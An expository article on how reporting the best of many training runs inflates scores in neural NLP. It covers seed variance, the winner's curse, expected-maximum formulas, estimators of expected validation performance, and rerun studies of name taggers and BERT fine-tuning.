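# Reporting the best of many scores in neural NLP: seed variance, hyperparameter tuning and fair comparison

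## From training run to published score

Natural language processing (NLP) is the part of computer science that builds programs to read, classify, translate or write human language. Nearly all of these programs are now neural networks, which contain many adjustable numbers called weights. A computer tunes the weights on example text until the network's outputs are close to the right ones. Researchers compare networks on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of examples with known answers. A paper that proposes a new method usually has a results table with one row per method and one score per benchmark. The case for the new method depends largely on it beating the baseline, an older or simpler method in the same table.

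A method does not have a single score, because two copies of the same network trained on the same data will get different questions wrong. Research groups train many copies while developing a method but publish one score, often the highest, and seldom say how many others there were. Publishing the highest of N scores as if it were an ordinary result is called best-of-N reporting. How badly it misleads readers depends on where in the process the score was chosen.

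### Inside a training run

Suppose a group is building a named entity recognition tagger, which marks the names of people, places and companies in news articles. The group picks an architecture (the layout of the network), a loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and an algorithm for adjusting the weights, then starts training. A run is one complete training of the model, ending in one set of scores.

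Chance affects training from the start. The program draws the initial weights at random and shuffles the training sentences before each epoch, or full pass through the data. Many networks also use dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each step. All of this randomness comes from a generator that turns one starting number, the seed, into a long stream of random-looking numbers. Reimers and Gurevych (2017) write in *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference* that changing the seed makes the network settle into a different local minimum, a set of weights that no small adjustment improves.

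The seed can change a model's score even when little of the training is random. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) took BERT, a language model that Google had already trained, and trained it further on specific tasks. They varied only the order of the training data and the starting weights of the final layer, which held 2,048 of the model's 340 million weights, and the scores still differed between runs. The run-to-run standard deviation measures this spread over many seeds. Models that write text usually pick each word by a weighted random draw, so a seed can also determine which answer the model gives in the test. Even using the same seed does not guarantee the same result. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, notes that TensorFlow, a widely used software library, has a history of giving different results from the same seed,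 especially on graphics processors.

Researchers choose other settings, called hyperparameters, before training. Examples are the dropout rate and the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. Nobody knows the best values in advance, so researchers search for them. Each run in the search is a trial, and the tuning budget is the number of trials or the computing time they take. Some groups work through a grid of values, some draw values at random and some follow hunches. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) rank following hunches as the least reproducible method, since different people make different decisions. They also allow the seed to count as a hyperparameter, so ten runs that differ only in their seeds can count as ten trials.

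Training goes on for thousands of steps, and the program can save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at any of them. The score therefore also depends on which checkpoint is used, a choice that is easy to miss because it happens inside a run. *ArchitectureIQ* (2026), a benchmark built from small training experiments, always takes the score from the end of training. Many groups instead keep the checkpoint that did best on held-out data. In the BERT experiments, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues checked every run ten times per epoch for three epochs, which gives thirty candidates per run. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so these amount to considerably fewer than thirty independent attempts, but a score from "one run" may already be the best of several.

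### Validation set, test set and metric

The held-out data comes in two parts. Researchers use the validation set, or development set, to choose among runs, and they are supposed to use the test set only for the final reported score. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in their textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models*, explain that a developer who tries many changes on the test set will notice which ones help and keep them, and so will tune the system to that set without ever training on it. They advise running on the test set only once, or a very few times.

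The usual procedure is therefore to train many models, score each on the validation set, and score only the best one on the test set. The best model's validation score tends to overstate its performance on new data, because the model won partly by being good and partly because the validation examples happened to suit it. This bias is called the winner's curse. The test score avoids it as long as nobody has used the test set for selection.

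A metric turns the model's answers into a number. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. It works badly when one answer dominates, and *Logistic Regression*, another chapter of the same textbook, has a good example. Out of a million tweets, 100 are about a company's pies. A program that labels every tweet "not about pie" is 99.99% accurate and useless. The textbook turns instead to precision, the share of the system's detections that are correct, and recall, the share of the real cases that it detects. The F1 score combines them:

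F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is closer to whichever is lower, precision or recall. A tagger with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5 gets an F1 of 0.64, where a plain average would give 0.70. The pie program has a recall of zero, so its F1 is also zero. Most words in a news article are not names, so a tagger that found no names would still have high accuracy. This is why work on named entity recognition reports F1.

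Language models, which predict the next word, have their own metric, perplexity. If a model gives a text of N words a total probability of P, its perplexity on that text is P^(−1/N). Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a language whose only words are red, blue and green. A model that gives each word a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3, the number of equally likely choices. A model that gives red 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on the text "red red red red blue". Lower is better, so reporting the best of several scores means reporting the lowest perplexity. The same goes for loss, the logarithm of perplexity, which papers on large models often report instead.

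### Ten runs, three numbers

Now let the group with the name tagger train it ten times, changing nothing but the seed. The figures here are invented.

| Run | Validation F1 | Test F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.2 | 89.9 |
| 2 | 89.8 | 90.4 |
| 3 | 90.6 | 90.0 |
| 4 | 89.4 | 89.3 |
| 5 | 90.9 | 90.3 |
| 6 | 90.1 | 89.6 |
| 7 | 90.5 | 90.7 |
| 8 | 89.7 | 90.0 |
| 9 | 89.5 | 90.1 |
| 10 | 89.3 | 89.7 |

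The results table has room for one score, and the group could report at least three. The method's mean test score over all runs is 90.0. Run 7 had the best test score, 90.7. Run 5 had the best validation score and got 90.3 on the test set, which was not used to choose it. A reader who sees only "90.7" or "90.3" cannot tell which kind of score it is. Someone who trains the tagger once should expect the mean. Run 5's test score is a fair estimate for one particular set of weights. Run 7's is not a fair estimate of either, because the group could identify that run only by looking at the test scores.

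The run with the best validation score can do worse than the average run on the test set. When Reimers and Gurevych retrained a tagger with 41 seeds, the run with the best validation score got 90.31 on the test set, while the median run got 90.81 and the best got 91.14.

Suppose a second group publishes method B, which is the first group's method under another name, with the same architecture, data and settings. The second group trains it once and gets 89.8. The first group prints the best of its ten test scores, 90.7. The table then shows the first group's method leading by 0.9 points, although the two methods are identical. That would be a respectable margin in this field. In 2016 two leading name taggers had published scores 0.27 points apart, and the paper introducing the higher-scoring one concluded that it was a significant improvement.

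The first group did not need unusual luck to get the higher score. The two rows come from eleven runs of the same method, ten by the first group and one by the second, and each run is equally likely to score highest. Ignoring ties, the first group's best run will therefore beat the second group's only run ten times out of eleven, whatever the distribution of scores. If scores are normally distributed, the lead averages about 1.5 run-to-run standard deviations. Here, the lead would have been 0.5 points if the first group had reported the run with the best validation score, and 0.2 points if it had reported its mean. That 0.2-point lead would have been due entirely to the luck of the second group's only run.

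*Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025), a study of training methods that protect individual records in the data, uses the term "seed hacking" for picking a few unusually good seeds for the proposed method. Its simulation drew both the "proposed method" and the "baseline" from the same runs of an image classifier, so any advantage came from the choice of seeds.

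### Claims about a model and claims about a method

The first group could truthfully say that run 7 scored higher than its rival's model on this test set. This is a model claim, a statement about one trained model. The group could not say that its method is better. That would be a method claim, a statement about the procedure that produces such models.

Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, uses two products to explain the difference between choosing a classifier and choosing a learning algorithm. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells trains one classifier and ships it in the instrument, so it needs the best single classifier it can find. A company that sells an e-mail program that learns each user's idea of junk mail ships the learning algorithm, which trains again on every customer's mail.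 The second company learns very little from one excellent classifier in the laboratory. Dietterich argues that comparing algorithms requires running each one several times and measuring how much the results vary.

Most NLP papers propose an architecture or training recipe for others to use, but their evidence is often a single trained model per method. Reimers and Gurevych (2018), in *Why Comparing Single Performance Scores Does Not Allow to Draw Conclusions*, tested whether that evidence is enough. They trained one tagging network 100,000 times on each of seven tasks, changing only the random seed. They assigned half of the models to "approach A" and half to an identical second approach, then compared the two as a paper would, using a significance test with the usual 5% threshold. Since the approaches were the same, about 5% of comparisons should have come out significant. With one run per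 approach, between 10.7% and 34.5% did, depending on the task.

They then ran each side fifty times and compared only the run from each that scored best on validation data, which is close to what careful groups do. The false alarm rate fell, but only to between 9.4% and 29.1%.

The significance test correctly showed that one trained model was better than the other. The usual test in NLP, the bootstrap, draws many artificial test sets from the real one and measures how often the lead survives. It holds the two models fixed throughout, so it was a mistake to conclude from the result that one method was better than the other.

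Choosing one of fifty runs by validation score does not make a comparison between methods reliable, as an example from Reimers and Gurevych shows. Two models from one method both score 78% on the validation set, but their true accuracies are 80% and 76%. On the test set they score 81% and 75%, while a rival method's model scores 79%. The validation scores are tied, so chance decides which model is chosen, and therefore whether the method appears to beat its rival or lose to it.

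Reimers and Gurevych give two definitions of a better method. Under the first, method A is better than method B if its expected score is higher. Under the second, A is better if a model trained with A has more than an even chance of beating a model trained with B. Both definitions concern distributions of scores, so testing them takes several runs per method. With 25 runs per method, the false alarm rate fell to about 5% under either definition. Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) take the same view of BERT in *The MultiBERTs*. They distinguish the artifact, meaning one released set of weights, from the procedure that made it, and treat the average over seeds as the natural summary of the procedure. They trained and released 25 copies of the model so that such averages could be computed.

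Bethard objects that varying the seed alone does not describe a method either. A method includes all the hyperparameter settings one might use with it, and runs that differ only in their seeds are a small, biased sample of those. Where the aim is to find the best model an architecture can produce, Bethard recommends tuning the seed like any other hyperparameter. The first point is right, so an average over seeds describes the method at only one setting. Tuning the seed, however, suits claims about a model better than claims about a method. Someone who adopts the tagger for medical records will have to retrain it, and a seed that did well on news articles probably won't help. They can expect the average score unless they run their own search. For those who do search, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues propose in *Show Your Work* a measure called expected validation performance, which is the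 average best validation score that a given tuning budget would yield.

Recent work on large models still often relies on a single run, mostly because runs are so expensive. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) reports that researchers comparing ways of training language models from scratch seldom repeat runs with independent seeds, and two other 2026 papers that trained models of one to eight billion weights used one run per method. *Closing the Loop* (2026), on models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly, also uses one seed per configuration, and it states that its error bars cover the choice of test questions but not the variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) points out that concluding recipe B is worse than recipe A because B scored lower assumes that running A again would give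 the same score.

### Four ways a comparison goes wrong

The simplest case is a lucky run. Researchers train each method once, one method gets a good seed, and the results table shows the effect of that seed as a difference between methods. Nobody has selected a favorable score, and running each method more times will fix the problem.

More runs do not correct for unequal tuning. Researchers may run two hundred trials to tune a new method's hyperparameters, then run the baseline with default settings or copy its score from an older paper. The baseline is then under-tuned, meaning that its hyperparameters were searched less thoroughly than the new method's. Averaging fifty runs of it gives a very precise estimate of its score with those hyperparameters, but not of the score it would reach with equal tuning.

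Selection on the reported data means choosing the seed, checkpoint or hyperparameters by their scores on the same examples used for the published score, as the first group did when it reported run 7. The published score is then subject to the winner's curse. This can happen without any intent to deceive, for instance when a benchmark's organisers keep the test answers private and researchers publish validation scores instead.

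Selective disclosure can mislead even when every published number is accurate, because the paper may leave out the nine other runs, the benchmarks on which the new method lost, or the count N. A reader who knew that 90.7 was the best of ten could discount it, but without that count it looks like the result of a single run.

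## The statistics of the best of several scores

A reader who knows that a tagger's 90.7 was the best of ten test scores can estimate how much that selection inflated it. The inflation depends on the number of runs and the spread of their scores. Choosing the run on validation data inflates the test score less, by an amount that can be calculated in a similar way.

### Why the best score rises with more runs

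An extra run can raise the best score but never lower it. When the runs are independent and no two scores tie, each of n runs is equally likely to be the highest, so the newest one sets a record with probability 1/n. That probability is 10% for the tenth run and 1% for the hundredth. The expected best therefore keeps rising, but more and more slowly.

To find out how far it rises, let F(x) be the probability that a single run scores x or less. The best of n runs is at most x only when all n of them are, and for independent runs those probabilities multiply:

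P(best of n ≤ x) = F(x)^n

If only one run in ten exceeds a score x, then F(x) = 0.9. The probability that none of ten runs exceeds x is 0.9^10, or 35%, and for twenty runs it is 12%. A group that trains twenty times and reports its best result therefore has an 88% chance of reporting a score from the top tenth of the method's distribution.

Averaging over this distribution gives the expected maximum. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, carried out the calculation for neural networks whose scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The integral reduces to

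expected best of n = μ + c(n) × σ

where c(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. No simple formula gives c(n) for every n, so people compute it numerically and look it up. A University of Washington table gives 1.16 for five draws, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. The web essay *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* extends the list and gives 2.51 for a hundred. According to the same list, doubling the advantage of five runs takes 61 runs.

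The ten test scores of the invented name tagger have a standard deviation of 0.41 points. The formula gives an expected best score 0.63 points above the mean, and the actual best, run 7, was 0.7 above it. When two groups use identical methods and each reports its best score, the group with more runs can expect a higher one. With twenty runs against five, the expected lead is 0.70 standard deviations.

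### What choosing on validation data gains on the test set

The run with the best validation score out of n is, on average, c(n) standard deviations above the mean on the validation set, but only part of that lead carries over to the test set.

Bajgar and colleagues worked out how much, on the assumption that validation and test scores are jointly normal. This means that each set of scores follows a normal distribution and that a plot of one against the other forms an elliptical cloud around a straight line. Write ρ for the correlation between them. A run with validation score v then has an expected test score of

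μ_test + ρ × (σ_test / σ_val) × (v − μ_val)

The best of n validation scores is μ_val + c(n) × σ_val on average. Putting that in place of v cancels the validation mean and standard deviation, which leaves

expected test score of the chosen run = μ_test + ρ × σ_test × c(n)

For the tagger, ρ is 0.53, so the formula predicts a gain of 0.53 × 0.41 × 1.54, or 0.33 points. Run 5, which had the best validation score, was 0.3 points above the mean on the test set. Ten runs would not normally match the formula this closely. The validation scores have a wider spread, 0.55 points, so the formulas predict that the best validation score will be about 0.84 points above the mean. The expected winner's curse is the difference between 0.84 and 0.33, or 0.51 points.

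The correlation depends heavily on what varies between runs. Bajgar and colleagues trained an image classifier 74 times and a reading-comprehension model 370 times with fixed hyperparameters, and found correlations of 0.10 and 0.18. When they drew the reading model's hyperparameters at random, the correlation rose to 0.83, probably because a bad learning rate hurts a model on both sets, while models trained with different seeds differ mostly in which questions they get right. The table gives the chosen run's expected lead over the method's mean test score, in test standard deviations, for each way of choosing the run. The reported correlations are rank correlations, so the last two columns are approximate.

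| Runs | Chosen by test score | Chosen by validation score, ρ = 0.83 | Chosen by validation score, ρ = 0.18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.28 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.55 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.08 | 0.45 |

Picking the best of several seeds on validation data therefore gains little at correlations this low, and barely distorts the comparison. Picking the best hyperparameters gains a lot, because the chosen model is better than a typical one from the search, but a rival tuned with fewer trials has had less chance of a similar gain.

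The normality assumption looks reasonable for scores that differ only by seed. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, took eight hyperparameter settings of an image classifier, from very good to very bad, and retrained each 128 times. The scores followed a bell curve at every setting except the worst. The assumption is less reasonable for a hyperparameter search, which usually produces a long tail of poor runs and a short tail of good ones.

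With random hyperparameters, the middle half of the reading model's accuracies spanned 2.9 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.15 if they are normally distributed. The formula then predicts that choosing the best run on validation data will gain 2.1 points with five runs and 3.3 with twenty. Bajgar and colleagues found an expected accuracy of 61.3% for one run, 63.3% for five and 63.5% for twenty, which are gains of 2.0 and 2.2 points over a single run. The prediction was close for five runs but about 50% too high for twenty, presumably because there were few very good settings left to find.

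### Expected validation performance

*Show Your Work*, the 2019 paper that proposed expected validation performance, does not assume that scores follow a particular distribution. Its method applies to random search, which draws each trial's hyperparameters independently from the same ranges. After B trials, a group uses all the validation scores to estimate the average best score from n trials, for every n from 1 to B. The group can plot these estimates as a curve without further training.

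The derivation starts from the same rule as before. If P(V ≤ v) is the probability that one trial scores v or less, the best of n independent trials is at most v with probability P(V ≤ v)^n. The probability that the best is exactly v is the probability that it is at most v, minus the probability that it is below v:

P(best of n = v) = P(V ≤ v)^n − P(V < v)^n

Nobody knows these probabilities, but the search provides an estimate of them. Sort the B scores from lowest to highest and call them v(1), v(2) and so on up to v(B). If there are no ties, i of the B scores are at most v(i) and i − 1 are below it. The estimated probability that v(i) is the best of n trials is therefore (i/B)^n − ((i−1)/B)^n. Multiplying each score by its probability and adding up gives the estimator:

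expected best of n = sum over i of v(i) × [ (i/B)^n − ((i−1)/B)^n ]

The estimator is a weighted average of the sorted scores, and the weights shift towards the highest scores as n grows. The equation printed in the original paper divides by n where it should divide by B, but the code correctly divides by B.

Suppose five trials give validation scores of 80, 82, 84, 86 and 90. For one trial every weight is 1/5, and the estimate is the mean, 84.4. For two trials the weights are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25:

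(1×80 + 3×82 + 5×84 + 7×86 + 9×90) / 25 = 86.32

For five trials the top score gets a weight of 67% and the estimate is 88.51. Best-of-N reporting would give 90.

Researchers had previously estimated such averages with the bootstrap. They drew n scores at random from the B they had, allowing repeats, noted the highest, and averaged the results over thousands of repetitions. The formula gives the value this procedure approaches as the number of repetitions grows, so it removes the noise from resampling. Bajgar and colleagues had published the same weights a year earlier and applied them to test scores, with the runs sorted by validation score. For the ten tagger runs with n = 5, their version gives 90.2, which is the test score to expect from training the tagger five times and keeping the run that does best on validation data. They suggest setting n to the number of models a user would realistically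 train, and chose five for their reading model because five two-hour runs fit into one night.

Expected validation performance is computed on the validation set, so it includes the winner's curse. It is mainly useful for comparing methods at equal budgets. *Show Your Work* used curves of expected validation performance to show that the leading method can change with the number of trials.

### Why the estimate comes out too low

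In the example with five scores, the 2019 estimator treats a search of two trials as two draws from the five scores with repeats allowed. In five of the 25 possible pairs, both draws are the same trial, so the pair amounts to a search of one trial. The best scores in those five pairs average 84.4, and those in the other twenty average 86.8. The average over all 25 pairs is 86.32.

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the estimator is too low on average for any n above 1, unless the scores do not vary at all. They compared it with an estimator that leaves out the repeats, by averaging the maximum over every set of n different trials:

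unbiased estimate for n trials = sum over i of v(i) × C(i−1, n−1) / C(B, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. In the example, the higher score is 90 in four of the ten pairs, 86 in three, 84 in two and 82 in one, so its average is 86.8.

This estimator is unbiased because any n different trials from a random search are themselves a random search of n trials. The maximum of each set therefore has the right expected value, and so does the average over all the sets. To compare this estimate with the 2019 one, Tang and colleagues added up the weight that each formula gives to the k lowest scores. The 2019 formula gives them (k/B)^n and the unbiased formula gives them C(k, n)/C(B, n), which is smaller for every k below B. With two trials, the four lowest scores in the example get 64% of the weight under the 2019 formula and 60% under the unbiased one. Because the 2019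 formula puts more weight on low scores, its estimate is never higher.

The downward bias can distort comparisons because it is larger for methods whose good results are rare. Tang and colleagues demonstrated this with two networks that sort news articles by topic, a simple multilayer perceptron (MLP) and an LSTM, which reads the text word by word. The LSTM is harder to tune but scores higher given enough trials. The researchers fitted smooth distributions to about 150 real trials of each network, treated those distributions as the truth, and simulated thousands of searches from them. With 25 trials per search, the average 2019 estimate was higher for the MLP at budgets of 20 to 25 trials, although the LSTM was better at those budgets.

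They also tested bootstrap confidence intervals for the estimate. A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments, but in simulated searches of 50 trials, coverage had already fallen to about 70% at a budget of 20.

The bootstrap fails here because it can never produce a score higher than the best one already seen. Suppose a group runs 50 trials and then 20 more. All 70 are equally likely to be the best, so the chance that one of the new trials beats all of the first 50 is 20 in 70, or 29%. The bootstrap estimates that chance as zero. The unbiased estimator also cannot exceed the best score already seen, and bootstrapping it does not produce valid intervals either.

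### The 2021 reply

The group behind *Show Your Work* answered the following year. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, accepted that their estimator was biased but argued that bias is only part of the error. An estimator can be right on average and still be far off in any one experiment. Mean squared error, the average squared distance from the truth, counts both problems:

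mean squared error = bias² + variance

They derived the estimators by counting the possible searches of n trials. If a search may repeat a trial and the order of trials matters, the count gives the 2019 estimator. If no trial may repeat, it gives the unbiased one, whether or not order matters. Allowing repeats but ignoring order gives a new estimator, which they proved is even more biased than the 2019 one. For the five scores in the example, the three estimators compare as follows.

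| Trials | 2019 estimator | Unbiased estimator | New 2021 estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.40 | 84.40 | 84.40 |
| 2 | 86.32 | 86.80 | 86.00 |
| 3 | 87.38 | 88.20 | 86.86 |
| 4 | 88.05 | 89.20 | 87.40 |
| 5 | 88.51 | 90.00 | 87.78 |

To measure the estimators' errors, Dodge and colleagues simulated searches of 30 trials with scores drawn from a roughly normal distribution, centred on 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.07. The unbiased estimator had the highest variance, while the new one had the lowest variance and the largest bias. The 2019 estimator was between them in both bias and variance, and had the lowest mean squared error.

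They then asked how often each estimator would lead a researcher to pick the wrong model. They ran 100 trials each of a convolutional network and a simpler linear model on sorting film reviews into five grades. Using all the trials, all three estimators ranked the convolutional network higher at every budget. They then drew searches of 15 to 30 trials from those results, 50,000 times for each size, and compared the models again. The unbiased estimator ranked the linear model higher more often than either of the biased ones did. They therefore recommended keeping the 2019 estimator.

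The test used a budget equal to the number of trials run. At that budget the unbiased estimator is the best score observed, as the last row of the table shows, while the 2019 estimator puts only about 64% of its weight on that score when B is 30 and spreads the rest over the next few. The result is therefore mostly a finding about best-of-N reporting. When two methods have the same number of trials, comparing their single best scores leads to the wrong choice more often than comparing averages over their top scores. The result does not answer the failure case from 2020, where the convolutional network led at every budget and the LSTM's advantage lay in rare high scores, to which the 2019 estimator gives less weight.

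With the number of trials that most groups run, the choice between the two estimators matters less than luck in the sample. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, drew 25 trials for each network from the MLP and LSTM data. The LSTM overtook the MLP after 20 trials under the 2019 estimator and after 13 under the unbiased one. When they drew another 25 trials for each, the LSTM never overtook the MLP under either estimator.

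They put a confidence band around the whole curve. To do this, they computed upper and lower bounds on F, the distribution of a single trial's score, and raised both to the power n to get bounds on the distribution of the best of n trials. In simulations based on 1,024 trials of each of two language models, the bands for the median curve contained the true curve exactly as often as their stated confidence level. They also showed that, at 80% confidence, bounding the curve from above for budgets of up to k trials takes about 6.25 × k trials. A search of 48 trials, which is generous by the field's standards, can therefore bound the curve from above only for budgets of up to about eight.

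### Limits of the method

Every formula here assumes independent trials. Random search and repeated runs with different seeds meet that condition. Tuning by hand does not, because a researcher who sees that a high dropout rate hurt the last model will try a lower one next. Automatic methods such as Bayesian optimization also choose each trial based on earlier ones. Researchers can still apply the formula to the resulting scores, but the curve no longer describes the search they ran.

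*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compares two algorithms for adjusting a network's weights, using 23 candidate settings per algorithm and task. It shuffles the settings 10,000 times and averages the best result so far at each position, which amounts to the unbiased estimator. Some of the 23 candidates were added after earlier results had come in, so the paper states that its curves summarise the finished pool of settings and do not predict how a new search would go.

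The curve also depends on the ranges the search draws from. If the group with scores of 80, 82, 84, 86 and 90 had narrowed its ranges beforehand to exclude the two worst settings, its expected score for one trial would have been 86.7 instead of 84.4. For two trials, the unbiased estimate would have risen from 86.8 to 88.7. The method would be no better, but it would be easier to tune because somebody had already done part of the tuning. Earlier experiments used to choose the ranges are not counted in n. *Show Your Work* acknowledges that different ranges could raise or lower its curves, and Lourie and colleagues, who chose theirs by intuition and past experience, warn that a fair comparison needs fair search spaces. I know of no formula that would correct for unfair ones.

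Finally, the curve stops at B, and *Show Your Work* makes no claim about larger budgets. An estimate built from observed scores cannot exceed the highest of them, so the curve flattens as n approaches B whether or not better settings exist. Readers can easily mistake this flattening for a sign that tuning is finished. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), a study of algorithms that learn to control simulated systems, found that the best score kept rising throughout searches of up to 200 trials. In continuous-control tasks, the ranking of the algorithms still depended on the budget after scores had begun to level off.

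Extrapolating past B requires further assumptions. Lourie, He and Cho (2025) assume that near the best settings the loss forms a smooth bowl, with normally distributed noise from the seeds. The share of settings within a given distance of the lowest possible loss is then proportional to that distance raised to the power d/2, where d is the number of effective hyperparameters, those that affect the loss near the optimum. Ignoring the noise, halving the remaining distance takes 2^(d/2) times as many trials, which is twice as many for two effective hyperparameters and eight times as many for six.

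They checked the assumption with 1,024 trials on each of three models, and it fitted between 34% and 57% of the scores well. Using only 48 of those trials, they could draw useful confidence bands beyond the 48th, whereas bands without the extra assumption stopped being useful after eight. However, they chose by eye the score where the bowl shape begins, and the one language model they trained from scratch had just 33 million weights.

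## Retraining the same model with different seeds

The formulas for the best of several scores require the standard deviation between runs, which results tables rarely report. Researchers have measured it directly by training the same model repeatedly with different seeds. They have done this for small taggers, for fine-tuning pretrained models and, with much more compute, for pretraining itself.

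### Two name taggers, retrained 127 times

In 2016, Ma and Hovy published a name tagger with an F1 of 91.21 on a standard set of news articles, and Lample and colleagues published one with 90.94, a difference of 0.27 points. Reimers and Gurevych used each group's released code to retrain its tagger, changing only the seed. They trained Ma and Hovy's tagger 86 times and the slower one by Lample and colleagues 41 times.

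| | Ma and Hovy | Lample and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Published F1 | 91.21 | 90.94 |
| Reruns | 86 | 41 |
| Lowest | 89.99 | 90.19 |
| Median | 90.64 | 90.81 |
| Highest | 91.00 | 91.14 |
| Standard deviation | 0.24 | 0.18 |

The reruns reverse the published order. The tagger by Lample and colleagues has a higher median and a smaller spread than Ma and Hovy's, and both differences are statistically significant. But the medians are only 0.17 points apart, which is less than either standard deviation. If the scores are roughly normal, a single run of Ma and Hovy's tagger would still beat a single run of the other about 28% of the time.

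Ma and Hovy's published score is also higher than all 86 reruns. The chance of that was 1 in 87 if the score came from one ordinary run, and 10 in 96 if it was the best of ten. Selection would therefore make the score less surprising, but still lucky. The reruns may also have differed from the original in some small way. Reimers and Gurevych note that software versions, the splitting of text into words and the treatment of ties can all change a score. We cannot tell from the reruns which explanation is right.

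These results also don't show that Lample and colleagues had the better idea. The main difference between the taggers is how they process the letters inside a word. Ma and Hovy used a convolutional network, which processes short groups of letters, and Lample and colleagues used an LSTM. When Reimers and Gurevych tried each in the same network, keeping everything else the same, they found no significant difference on name tagging.

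Reporting the run with the best validation score would have gained little here. Across the 41 reruns of Lample and colleagues' tagger, the correlation between validation and test scores was only 0.229. With that correlation and a test standard deviation of 0.18, the validation-choice formula gives an expected gain of 0.06 points for the best of ten seeds and 0.09 for the best of 41. Choosing on the test set would gain about 0.38 with 41 seeds. Because 0.229 is a rank correlation, the 0.06 and 0.09 are approximate, but both are far below the 0.27 points that separated the published scores.

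Choosing a run by its validation score also leaves its test score almost as uncertain as picking a run at random. With a correlation this low, the test scores of runs that share a validation score spread 97% as widely as those of all runs. The run with the best validation score got 90.31 on the test set, only 0.12 above the worst of the 41 runs, while the run with the second-best validation score got 91.00.

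### The same test on 1,830 networks

Two taggers might be unusual, so Reimers and Gurevych repeated the exercise on five tasks. They drew 1,830 network configurations at random, varying settings such as the number of layers and the dropout rate, and trained each one twice with different seeds. The table gives the gap between the two test scores, in points.

| Task | Configurations | Median gap | 95th percentile | Largest gap |
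|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 269 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 1.55 |
| Chunking (finding phrases) | 385 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Name tagging | 406 | 0.38 | 1.08 | 2.59 |
| Entity recognition | 405 | 0.72 | 2.10 | 8.23 |
| Event detection | 365 | 0.43 | 1.23 | 1.73 |

On name tagging, two runs of one network typically differ by more than the 0.27 points between the two published taggers.

If seed noise were normal and equally large in every configuration, the 95th percentile of the gap between two seeds' scores would be 2.9 times the median gap. The measured ratio is within a few percent of this on every task except part-of-speech tagging, where Reimers and Gurevych had cut the training set to 500 sentences. But noise of the usual size would almost never produce the largest gaps, such as the one on entity recognition, where one network scored 82.5 with one seed and 74.3 with another.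 Most seeds shift the score slightly, but occasionally one lowers it a lot.

Comparisons can still be informative despite seed noise. Reimers and Gurevych also compared two designs for a tagger's last layer. A softmax layer labels each word separately, while a conditional random field (CRF) picks the best sequence of labels for the whole sentence. They trained both versions of each configuration. On name tagging, the CRF scored higher in 90.5% of 232 configurations, with a median lead of 0.66 points. On event detection, softmax scored higher in 62% of 202 configurations, but its median lead was only 0.15 points, about a third of the typical seed gap. A difference that small is detectable only because comparing hundreds of pairs averages out the noise.

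### Fine-tuning BERT

By 2019 most NLP groups had switched from training networks from scratch to fine-tuning a pretrained model such as BERT, which means training it further on a small dataset for one task.

Dodge and colleagues (2020) measured how much difference the seed makes when it changes only the data order and the starting weights of the last layer. They used the large version of BERT on four tasks from GLUE, a collection of tests of English understanding. MRPC asks whether two sentences mean the same, RTE whether one sentence follows from another, CoLA whether a sentence is grammatical, and SST whether a film review is positive. On the first three, they combined 25 seeds for the weights with 25 for the data order, for 625 runs per task. On SST, which has far more training data, they combined 15 with 15. The four tasks took 2,100 runs in total.

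The standard deviation of the validation score was 6.1 points on MRPC, 6.9 on RTE and 0.28 on SST. On CoLA, where random guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1, it was 0.10. On the three small tasks, some runs diverged, meaning that training broke down and the model did little better than always giving the most common answer, so the scores did not follow a bell curve.

The best of the 625 runs on RTE scored 77.3, while two earlier papers had reported 70.0 and 70.4 for the same model and procedure. On MRPC the best run scored 91.4, above the published scores of three newer models, XLNet (89.2), RoBERTa (90.9) and ALBERT (90.9). A reader comparing these scores would have concluded that plain BERT was the best of the four at detecting paraphrases. However, these are validation scores, and Dodge and colleagues used the same scores to pick the best runs. The RTE validation set has 277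 examples, so going from 70.4 to 77.3 takes 19 more correct answers. Part of that rise is due to the winner's curse and would not carry over to new sentences.

The 25-by-25 design can also be used to test whether some seeds are consistently better than others. Dodge and colleagues compared the best seed with the worst on each task, separately for weights and data order, and got a p-value below 0.05 in all eight comparisons. But they chose those seeds after seeing the results. There are 300 ways to pair 25 seeds and 105 ways to pair 15. Multiplying each p-value by the number of possible pairs, a cautious correction, leaves only two of the eight below 0.05.

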